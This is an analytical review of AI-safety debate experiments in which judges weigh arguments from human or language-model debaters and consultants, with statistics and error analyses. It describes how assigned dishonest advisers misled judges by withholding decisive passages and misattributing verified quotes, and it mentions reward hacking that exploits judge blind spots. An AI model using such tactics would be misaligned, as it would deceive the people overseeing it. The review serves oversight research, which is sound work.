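Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which nobody points out what a model's answer leaves out. An early sign of this problem is sycophancy, in which models tell users what they seem to want to hear. In consultancy the dishonesty is explicit, because the adviser has to mislead the judge half the time.

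The 50% rate also means that judges start with even odds, as they do in debate. A real assistant would probably be right more often, so judges' accuracy in consultancy doesn't show how well raters do today. Consultancy is still a nontrivial baseline, because the judge knows which answer the consultant is defending, and so would be suspicious of a consultant who refused to produce evidence. The judge can also keep asking questions for as long as the answers seem worth the penalty.

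### An example: the spy and the Cubans

Michael and colleagues published transcripts of a debate and a consultancy on the same question, which they picked because debate succeeded and consultancy failed. The question is why Pashkov, a Soviet spy in the story *The Cool War*, sells small arms to two Cubans. The right answer is that he wanted to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

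The debater defending the wrong answer had an excellent quote, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The other debater quoted a later passage in which the police have arrested the Cubans, who say that a fat little Russian framed them. After the opening statements, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability.

The judge then asked whether the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and the honest debater found a line in which Pashkov describes himself as short and fat. When the judge asked how the framing worked, the honest debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov takes an invoice from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. The judge noticed that this evidence came later in the story than the arms sale and that the opponent had not contested it. The judge stopped after three rounds, assigning a 99% probability to the right answer.

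The consultant in the other transcript defended the distractor and relied on the same line about disturbances. This judge was suspicious early on and asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest, but ended the quote before the Cubans' claim that someone had framed them, and never quoted Pashkov leaving the invoice in the car. The judge demanded the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After eleven speeches from the consultant, the judge finally assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer, but noted that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

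The second judge knew what to worry about but didn't know which passage to ask for. In the debate, the opposing debater had read the story and could supply that passage.

### A gap of ten points

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues reported p = 0.04, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. Two other conditions used GPT-4 instead of the human debaters and consultants.

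They did not give a confidence interval for the gap, but their figures are enough to work one out. The percentages in their table of errors fit 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy. That makes 130 right out of 154, or 84.4%, and 71 right out of 96, or 74.0%, a gap of 10.5 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.844 × 0.156 / 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 / 96) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 points. The 95% interval is 10.5 points plus or minus 1.96 times this, so it runs from almost exactly zero to about 21 points.

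The result barely reaches the conventional threshold for significance. The p-value would have been about 0.07 if one more judge had been right in consultancy, or about 0.06 if one more had been wrong in debate. With samples of this size, a gap must be about ten points to be significant. If the true benefit of debate is five points, this study could have found a significant effect only by overestimating it. The finding that debate did better is therefore more trustworthy than the ten-point estimate, particularly since Khan and colleagues later found a difference in the same direction.

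The calculation also treats every verdict as independent, although many of the debates shared a story, a question or a judge. Michael and colleagues found that verdicts on the same story or question varied about as much as verdicts in general, which suggests that shared material had little effect. They also fitted a model that allowed for differences in skill between judges. This barely changed the gap between debate and consultancy, which was again narrowly significant (p = 0.0487). In this model, the odds of a correct verdict in consultancy were about half those in debate, which for a typical judge means about 75% accuracy instead of 86%.

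The gap comes from dishonest consultants, who deceived the judge 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest, slightly more often than in debate. An opponent seems to add little when the consultant is honest, but the judge can't tell when that is the case.

Debate also came fairly close to the best result these questions allow. Michael and colleagues used the debaters' ratings of the official answers to estimate that a perfect judge would agree with those answers about 92.5% of the time, 8.5 percentage points more often than the debate judges did.

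### Shorter debates, less evidence and too much confidence

Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took 4.0, which matches the abstract's claim that debates were 68% as long. The difference in total text was smaller because the two debaters together wrote 1,319 characters per round, compared with a consultant's 1,004. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,600 characters per debate and 4,000 per consultancy.

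Judges also needed less evidence in debate, where they saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancy. For a story of average length, 3.5% is about 970 characters, or a long paragraph. Michael and colleagues suggested that a consultant has to keep quoting because the judge can't trust anything else the consultant says, while a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. The Cool War transcripts fit this explanation, since the judge in the debate gave weight to the opponent's silence.

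Judges were better calibrated in debate, with an expected calibration error of 0.11 compared with 0.17 in consultancy. When their confidence was below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debate and overconfident in consultancy. Above 90%, they were overconfident in both. In debate, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

The scoring rule penalizes such mistakes heavily. Judges averaged −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. On average, judges in consultancy would have scored better by saying 50% at the start and stopping, and judges in debate scored only slightly better than that. A judge who said 84% at the end of every debate, and was right 84% of the time, would have averaged between −0.7 and −0.8.

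In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, co-author Bowman said that judges confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions, which would be about ten of the 154 debates. Bowman found the overall result both reassuring and worrying, because the debaters had come in for several hours a week for months and judges still made these mistakes.

### Why judges went wrong

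Michael and colleagues went through every debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. One verdict could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debate | Wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
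| Dishonest side played on a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% | 4% |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 8% | 8% |
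| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 8% | 4% |
| Question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 4% | 4% |
| Right answer required large inferences | 4% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

In 13 of the 25 failed consultancies, a dishonest consultant withheld the evidence that would have settled the question. Careful questioning sometimes drew it out, but Michael and colleagues expected this to get harder with longer texts and more skilful deceivers.

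The failures in debate look more like ordinary mistakes. In a third of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody had a chance to answer the argument that decided the verdict. The scoring rule was supposed to prevent this by deducting only a little for each extra round. Michael and colleagues suspected that judges were also discouraged by the time and effort of another round, which the score did not include. They proposed requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of mind.

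They concluded that more careful judges and stronger debaters could raise accuracy further. Bowman was less hopeful in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* and saw no easy improvement left that would make the method really robust. The table can't settle this because each percentage in the debate column is based on at most eleven cases, and 4% is a single debate. The people who assigned the causes had also designed the study, and several had debated and judged in it.

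The table also leaves out mistakes that led to right verdicts, because it covers only wrong ones. When the dishonest debater missed a good argument, the judge probably reached the right verdict, so the case wasn't reviewed. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that some of the 84% may be due to such failures. Their debaters may have missed strong ways of arguing for a wrong answer or given up on them too early. Checking this would have been hard, because the researchers would have had to invent the missing arguments and guess how the judge and the opponent would have reacted.

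### Weaknesses of the comparison

Debates began in February, but Michael and colleagues did not develop consultancy until June. People joined and left over the spring and summer, and some worked much faster than others, so different mixes of debaters and judges produced the debate and consultancy results.

It is hard to say which method this favoured. By June the participants had more practice at judging, which should have helped them in consultancy. But they had months of experience with debate and none with consultancy, and the group's regular feedback sessions began only after they knew debate well. The model adjusts for differences between judges, but not for who was debating or for practice, and the same judge may have been better in July than in March. Randomly assigning people to debate or consultancy over the same weeks would have avoided these problems.

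Six participants were also members of the research team. They knew whether they were in a debate or a consultancy, and what the group hoped to find. They had no financial reason to favour debate, but the result is so close to the threshold for statistical significance that a small difference in effort could have mattered.

The other main limitation is the task. All the questions were about science fiction stories, and a few quotes were usually enough to answer them. Michael and colleagues pointed out that an experienced specialist may instead recognise a pattern from thousands of cases without being able to point to any short piece of evidence for it. On other questions, the best arguments on both sides might be too complicated for the judge to follow. The researchers hoped that judges would then report low confidence, but the judges in their study were overconfident when they gave their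 highest ratings.

The study also did not test judges who already held an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a test with people who held mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides judged claims 4% to 10% more accurately than those who heard one adviser.

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) still regarded the study as evidence that developers should use debate for hard tasks once models can argue well enough. But he stressed that it covered only one domain and that a Google DeepMind group had since failed to find a benefit on several other tasks. A larger limitation, in his view, was that the study showed only that a supervisor can judge more accurately with debate, whereas the aim is to train models that are reliably truthful. Training would raise problems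 that the experiment avoided, such as how to reward the debaters when both answers are wrong, which never happened in the QuALITY debates.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) ran similar experiments with language models in every role in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Most of debate's advantage disappeared when the judge read speeches from two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. The 2023 study had no such condition, so it's unclear how much its judges gained from the debaters' replies to each other and how much from hearing both sides.

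## The 2024 study with language-model debaters

The 2023 result came from human debaters, but debate is meant to supervise AI systems. Michael and colleagues had also tried GPT-4 as the debater and found no benefit. In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported the first clear evidence that debates between language models help human judges. Their paper won a Best Paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

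An earlier hint came from the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, later a co-author of the 2024 paper, described debates between copies of the model Claude 2 on the same kind of question. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and a judge model, not a person, picked an answer without seeing the story. The judge was right on 73.1% of 500 questions before training and 77.7% after, compared with about 67% for a judge model that saw only the question and the answers.

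### Three rounds and 900 words

In Khan and colleagues' main test, both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. They could read the whole story, but the judge had no access to it. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, also without access to the story, picked the most persuasive one (best-of-16).

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the debaters wrote at the same time and could see only what both had written in earlier rounds. Their instructions were to give enough context in the first round for someone who did not know the story, attack the opponent's argument in the second, and answer the opponent's criticisms in the third. Khan and colleagues considered three rounds the minimum for this kind of exchange.

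Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so both formats had a limit of 900 words over three rounds. Most of the group's early trials had not equalised the lengths, so debate may have done better only because judges had more to read. Model judges also tended to favour longer arguments, even weaker ones. The equal limit removes length as an explanation for debate's advantage. If anything, it favours the honest consultant, who has 900 words to argue for the right answer, while an honest debater has 450.

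Each procedure had two versions. In the static version, the judge read a finished transcript and then decided. In the interactive version, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds, then waited 30 to 60 seconds for the models to reply. Consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so GPT-4-Turbo did this in the static version.

### How the quote checker works

Because the judge couldn't see the story, a debater could invent passages, as language models sometimes do. Khan and colleagues therefore had the debaters put tags around every quote. A program searched the story for exactly the same words in the same order, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked quotes with a match as verified and highlighted them in green on the judge's screen. It marked the others as unverified and highlighted them in yellow. A quote with one wrong word failed, even if the mistake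 was innocent. The program did not check quotes without tags, and judges had to treat those as unverified too.

The marks are useful only if judges pay attention to them, and at first the model judges did not. Khan and colleagues took finished debates on 150 questions and changed one side's verified quotes to unverified. With the original instructions, this made almost no difference to the judge's accuracy. After the group wrote more explicit instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotes were marked unverified and low when the honest debater's were, as expected if the judge uses the marks. Human judges seem to have needed less instruction. In a survey during the trials, 13 of 16 said they relied mostly on quotes.

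A verified mark guarantees only that the quoted words appear in the text. It doesn't show who is speaking, when, or what comes next, so a dishonest debater can still misuse a real passage. In two of the published debates, the outcome depended on this.

In the first, a girl called Teena goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The right answer is that they look for uranium, find none and have lunch. The distractor is that Eddie teaches her all about isotopes on the hike. The dishonest debater, who defended the distractor, had a long verified quote in which Eddie explains isotopes. The opponent replied that this happens at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie to explain what a radioisotope is. In the last round, the dishonest debater stopped disputing the timing and argued that Teena was learning throughout the story. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

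In the second debate, two aliens on Earth compare jobs. Paul is looking for a supply of meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The question is what Paul is doing in Tangier. Each debater quoted one of the two job descriptions and attributed it to Paul. Both quotes were marked as verified because both appear in the story. The next lines show that Paul is the one looking for meat, because he frowns and complains that the narrator's business could spoil a lot of it. The honest debater never quoted those lines and instead repeated the same quote in all three rounds. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence, explaining that the highlighting on the dishonest debater's quote made it easier to believe, wrongly, that Paul was the speaker.

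### Results for human and model judges

The human judges were 21 trained crowdworkers. In the main test they made 953 judgements on 47 questions, each about a different story. As in the 2023 study, Khan and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

| Help the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
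| None | 60% | 48% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one, where the result was only just significant (p = 0.048). Overall accuracy in debate was the same in both versions, so the difference in p-values comes mainly from consultancy.

The ten-point gap is the same size as in 2023, but the estimate is much more precise. The error figures are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts in debate and 104 in consultancy. If each procedure accounted for about half of the 953 judgements, the standard error of the gap is about 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 15 points, compared with almost zero to 21 in 2023. Each judge made about 45 judgements and several people judged each question, so the judgements are not independent and the true interval is probably somewhat different.

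The design also avoids the main weakness of the 2023 comparison, in which consultancy began months after debate. In the 2024 study, the same judges worked on both debate and consultancy over the same four weeks, in random order, and every question appeared under every procedure. Differences in judges' skill or question difficulty should therefore largely cancel out. The models also wrote a new transcript for every judgement, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusually good or bad debates.

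Before the main test, the group ran seven smaller trials, each with new questions. It changed the models, instructions and length limits between trials, but debate beat consultancy in every trial that included both. Across these trials and the main test, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%.

The comparison with unaided judges is less exact. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% accuracy in January 2024, after the main test had begun, using 480 judgements on 24 other questions. Some questions are easier to guess than others, so another set could have given a different figure. If accuracy without help varied by about 25 points from question to question, the average over 24 questions would have a standard error of about five points. The exact size of the 28-point gain from debate is therefore uncertain, but the gain is far too large to be explained by the choice of questions.

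The model judge answered the same 47 questions in all three conditions. Its 48% accuracy without help suggests that it had not memorized the stories in training and could not guess the answers from their wording. Consultancy raised its accuracy by only six points. On a larger set of 400 questions, the judge was again more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help.

It is harder to tell how close debate came to the best possible result. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, of the gap between no help and the full text. On the larger set the share was about 60%. Khan and colleagues did not test people with the full text. They used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had reported for hard questions, one point above the 88% scored by people judging debates. People who read the stories in the 2024 test would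 probably do better than 89%, because its questions were ones that all the untimed readers had got right.

### Confidence and doubtful verdicts

Human judges stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. They could not choose 50%, so they always had to favour one answer. Their Brier scores were lower, and so better, in debate than in consultancy.

The 2024 judges were underconfident in debate, as they were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. The judges in the 2023 study were overconfident when they were most certain. Part of this difference may come from the scale, which did not let judges report more than 95% even if they were certain and almost always right. The 2024 judges had also practised giving calibrated probabilities.

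In static debate, 65% of verdicts had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the less confident verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy at every confidence threshold Khan and colleagues set.

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge. It sometimes changed its verdict when the experimenters swapped the order of the answers, despite being more than 98% confident. They had model judges assess every debate in both orders to stop answer order from distorting the accuracy figures.

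Accuracy in debate also rose, to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's judgements on a question and gave more weight to confident ones. This may overstate what a panel watching a single debate could achieve, because each judge had read a different transcript and pooling therefore also averaged out the debaters' mistakes. Khan and colleagues left open how much of the gain came from combining judges and how much from combining transcripts.

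### Poor quotes and withheld evidence

The researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story for each of the 161 wrong verdicts. As in the 2023 analysis, a wrong verdict could have several causes.

| Cause | Wrong verdicts in debate | Wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| Honest side did not answer the opponent adequately | 26% | – |
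| Right answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| Judge misread something or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Right answer required large inferences | 14% | 4% |
| Exchange was hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 5% | 3% |
| Honest side did not address the judge's concern | 5% | 3% |
| Judge selected the wrong answer by accident | 4% | 3% |
| Judge made an invalid inference | 2% | 4% |
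| Honest side used unverified quotes | 0% | 3% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | – | 14% |

As in 2023, the main problem with consultancy was that the consultant could leave out evidence for the right answer. One question was why nobody in a small town had heard of a man called Haron Gorka. The right answer was that he was a visitor from another star system, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. When the judge asked directly whether he might be an interstellar visitor, the consultant kept quoting townspeople who did not know him and never mentioned a line about centuries spent visiting star systems. The judge found no evidence for the right answer and chose the wrong one with 55% confidence.

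Persistent questions sometimes help even without the missing passage. In another consultancy, a judge asked repeatedly for proof that a senator had reprimanded one of the characters, and rejected the claim when the consultant could offer only inferences.

The usual problem in debate was that the honest debater failed to use the best evidence, as in the Tangier example. The story often contained a line that clearly supported the right answer or refuted the opponent, but the debater did not quote it. Debaters also repeated quotes instead of finding new ones. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters, rather than the judges, limited accuracy.

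Their conclusion fits the table, but better debaters would not necessarily remove most of the errors. As in 2023, the researchers reviewed only wrong verdicts, so the table leaves out most of the dishonest debaters' mistakes. A more capable model would presumably make fewer mistakes whichever side it argued.

About a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debate involved an answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotes, a problem Barnes had also found in earlier trials. The problem was uncommon on these questions, contributing to about 15 wrong verdicts in some 480 debates. Selecting unambiguous questions probably helped.

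### What the result depends on

Khan and colleagues limited their claim to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without the quote checker, they wrote, a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. Model judges were most accurate when they saw quotes without arguments. Other subjects would need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. A scientific question might also require far more evidence than a short story contains, and some of a model's knowledge may not be traceable to any source.

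The second limitation is that the models sometimes conceded when defending a wrong answer. Developers had trained them to be helpful and truthful. A concession gives the judge the right answer, so it makes a procedure look more accurate than it would be with a model that kept arguing for the wrong one.

The researchers tried to prevent concessions by giving both debaters the same instructions and by choosing instructions that won debates rather than ones that raised judge accuracy. QuALITY's long stories also helped, because they usually contain some quotes that seem to support the distractor. But rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions produced concessions on another 3% of questions. Dishonest consultants could concede too, so it is unclear whether concessions widened or narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues said they did not know whether debate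 would work with deceptive models.

The study also tested only an information gap between debaters and judge, since GPT-4-Turbo could fill every role. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving said that debaters might have a different kind of advantage in tasks that depend on reasoning or on a skill such as wiring a house.

These results also come from the models of early 2024, and later experiments have used much stronger ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Both people and models such as GPT-5.2 judged the debates, which involved no hidden text.

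## Tests without a hidden story, 2024 to 2026

The positive results on QuALITY all came from experiments that hid information from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, points out that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning abilities intact. Someone who supervises a more capable system might have all the evidence and still be unable to work out what follows from it.

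Khan and colleagues ran a few side tests on question sets with no hidden text, and debate did no better than asking the judge directly. But as Kenton and colleagues pointed out, the judge in those tests was the same model as the debaters. The debaters had neither a private text nor greater ability than the judge, so the tests couldn't show much about supervising a stronger system.

### Nine question sets and four model judges

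Kenton and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, with language models in every role. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. The group took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced each to two options.

- **Hidden text.** Three sets gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and a set of very hard science questions with an expert's explanation of the right answer.
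- **No hidden text.** Five sets gave both sides the same information. They covered exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation.
- **Images.** One set had college-level questions about images that everyone could see.

Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Consultants argued once for each answer, as in Khan and colleagues' study. Kenton and colleagues also asked each judge to answer alone.

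Debate beat consultancy on all three types of question. When only the debaters could read the text, debate also beat the judge's unaided answers, except when the judge was Gemma 7B. The QuALITY result therefore held for other texts and other models. All four judges did even better when they could read the text themselves.

On the five sets with no hidden text, the comparison with the judge's unaided answers came out differently for each judge.

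| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Lower |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and there too debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues gave most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Only one of the two favored judges improved significantly with debate, which is weak evidence that debate helps. If debate made no difference to either judge, and the two tests were independent, there would be about a 7% chance of getting at least one p-value this low.

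The test would also often have missed a true gain of two or three points. The five sets contain 640 questions, so if accuracy was around 70%, the standard error of the difference between two conditions was roughly 2.6 points, or somewhat less because both conditions used the same questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises the result as no significant gain over asking the weak judge directly, but this summary leaves out GPT-3.5.

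### Judges who missed the winning argument

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, where the task is to work out what follows from some rules and facts about an imaginary creature. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not make use of this.

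The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that favoured the wrong answer. In two, the judge considered only part of the question, encouraged by the dishonest debater. Two more came from poor arguments by the honest side, one from a logical error by the judge, and one from a question that the judge could not settle without outside information.

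Most wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates involved poor quotes by the honest side, which a stronger debater could avoid. It is less clear how a stronger debater could help a judge who read the decisive argument but did not follow it. The sample is small, though, and this judge was as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that the judges' training was partly responsible, since developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates.

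### When advisers choose their own side

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when advisers are assigned a side, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when an adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself. The adviser argues alone in "open consultancy", while in "open debate" a second model defends the other answer. The group took these cases from its existing exchanges, selecting those in which a model had happened to defend its own choice.

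The adviser's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, judges found the adviser about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less likely to accept a right answer than in open consultancy, and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

These two effects can offset each other. In a hypothetical example, an adviser is right on 84 of 100 questions, and a judge in open consultancy accepts 90% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge reaches about 77 correct verdicts (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 16) and accepts about 14 wrong answers. If the judge in open debate accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, it reaches about 75 correct verdicts (0.8 × 84 + 0.5 × 16) but accepts only eight wrong answers.

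Debate is slightly less accurate in this example, but it is better if the judge's verdicts are used for training, because every wrong answer the judge accepts teaches the model to repeat the mistake. A judge who accepted every answer would get 84 right, more than under either procedure, so a weak judge can easily reduce accuracy.

On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with open debate. On other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate's consistent lead over consultancy in the main experiment therefore depended on assigning the adviser a side.

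### Critics for code, logic and mathematics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let both debaters choose what to argue. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, read it and decided whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic. The judge could see the problem and the solution throughout.

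The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. In June the same researchers added olympiad-level mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026).

Their main measure was macro-F1 rather than accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. If 60 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, accuracy is 60%, but macro-F1 is only (0.75 + 0) / 2, or about 0.38, because the judge identifies none of the incorrect solutions.

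The table gives macro-F1 for each pair of models. In the "solution only" condition, the judge saw the solution but no speeches. The last column gives the difference in plain accuracy between debate and consultancy, with its 95% interval.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
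| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
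| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy for five of the eight pairs. The benefit looks smaller when debate is compared with the "solution only" baseline. In mathematics, a proposer's defence of its own work made every judge less accurate, so part of debate's advantage over consultancy came from avoiding that harm. The gpt-oss judge did as well with the solution alone as with a debate, and the smallest Qwen judge did better with the solution alone. Debate improved on both baselines for four pairs, though one of those gains was small.

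The size of the gains also depends on the judge's prompt. When Elasky and colleagues gave the larger Qwen judge a simpler prompt on the code problems, consultancy improved and debate's lead in macro-F1 fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, though it remained highly significant.

On the code and logic tasks, the successful debates reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions they rejected. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

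### How able the judge has to be

In their June post, Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability, which differs from task to task. That level is hard to determine. On code, the judge that gained from debate could solve 65% of the problems alone, and the two that didn't gain could solve 59% and 52%. But on logic puzzles, the two judges that gained could solve only 13% and 29% alone. The judge gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from debate on code, but in mathematics it did better with debate than with consultancy.

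Their earlier paper offers a better explanation. Two conditions predicted which of the first five pairs would benefit: the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Ability alone did not predict this. In the two code pairs that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had nothing useful to pass on. Those judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% of those from consultancy but only 31% of those from debate, where it otherwise mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. Elasky and colleagues presented this explanation as a hypothesis, because it rests on five pairs and both conditions failed together.

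Even the judges that benefited may have relied heavily on the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics are more often wrong on hard problems. Still, Elasky and colleagues thought much of the judges' behaviour was probably "just rubber stamping". The high rates of checking they found for the same judge don't contradict this, because those figures cover only correct verdicts.

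Replying to the post, Michael objected that the procedure was not really adversarial debate and sounded more like "a scaffolded grader". This matters because debate is meant to work even when one side is lying, but a judge who copies the critic does well only if the critic is trying to be right.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved further from adversarial debate by having two models look for the point their disagreement depended on and change their minds if persuaded. Judge accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% for standard debate, but the method assumes that the models are broadly honest.

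*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a 2026 study of training with an AI judge, found that debate training in mathematics made models less prone to earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Debaters found it considerably harder to learn to convince the judge of a true solution than to point out errors or exploit blind spots. The study also cautions that judges may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question has no checkable answer.

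### People with opinions about COVID-19

Two groups have used human judges to test debate outside reading comprehension. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The 121 claims came from a set that experts had checked against journal articles.

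Copies of GPT-4o served as the debaters and consultants in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Each exchange lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The models had reference sources to cite, so this was not a clean test of debate without private text. But the judges also gave an answer before each exchange, so debate can be compared with what the same people thought unaided.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
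|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

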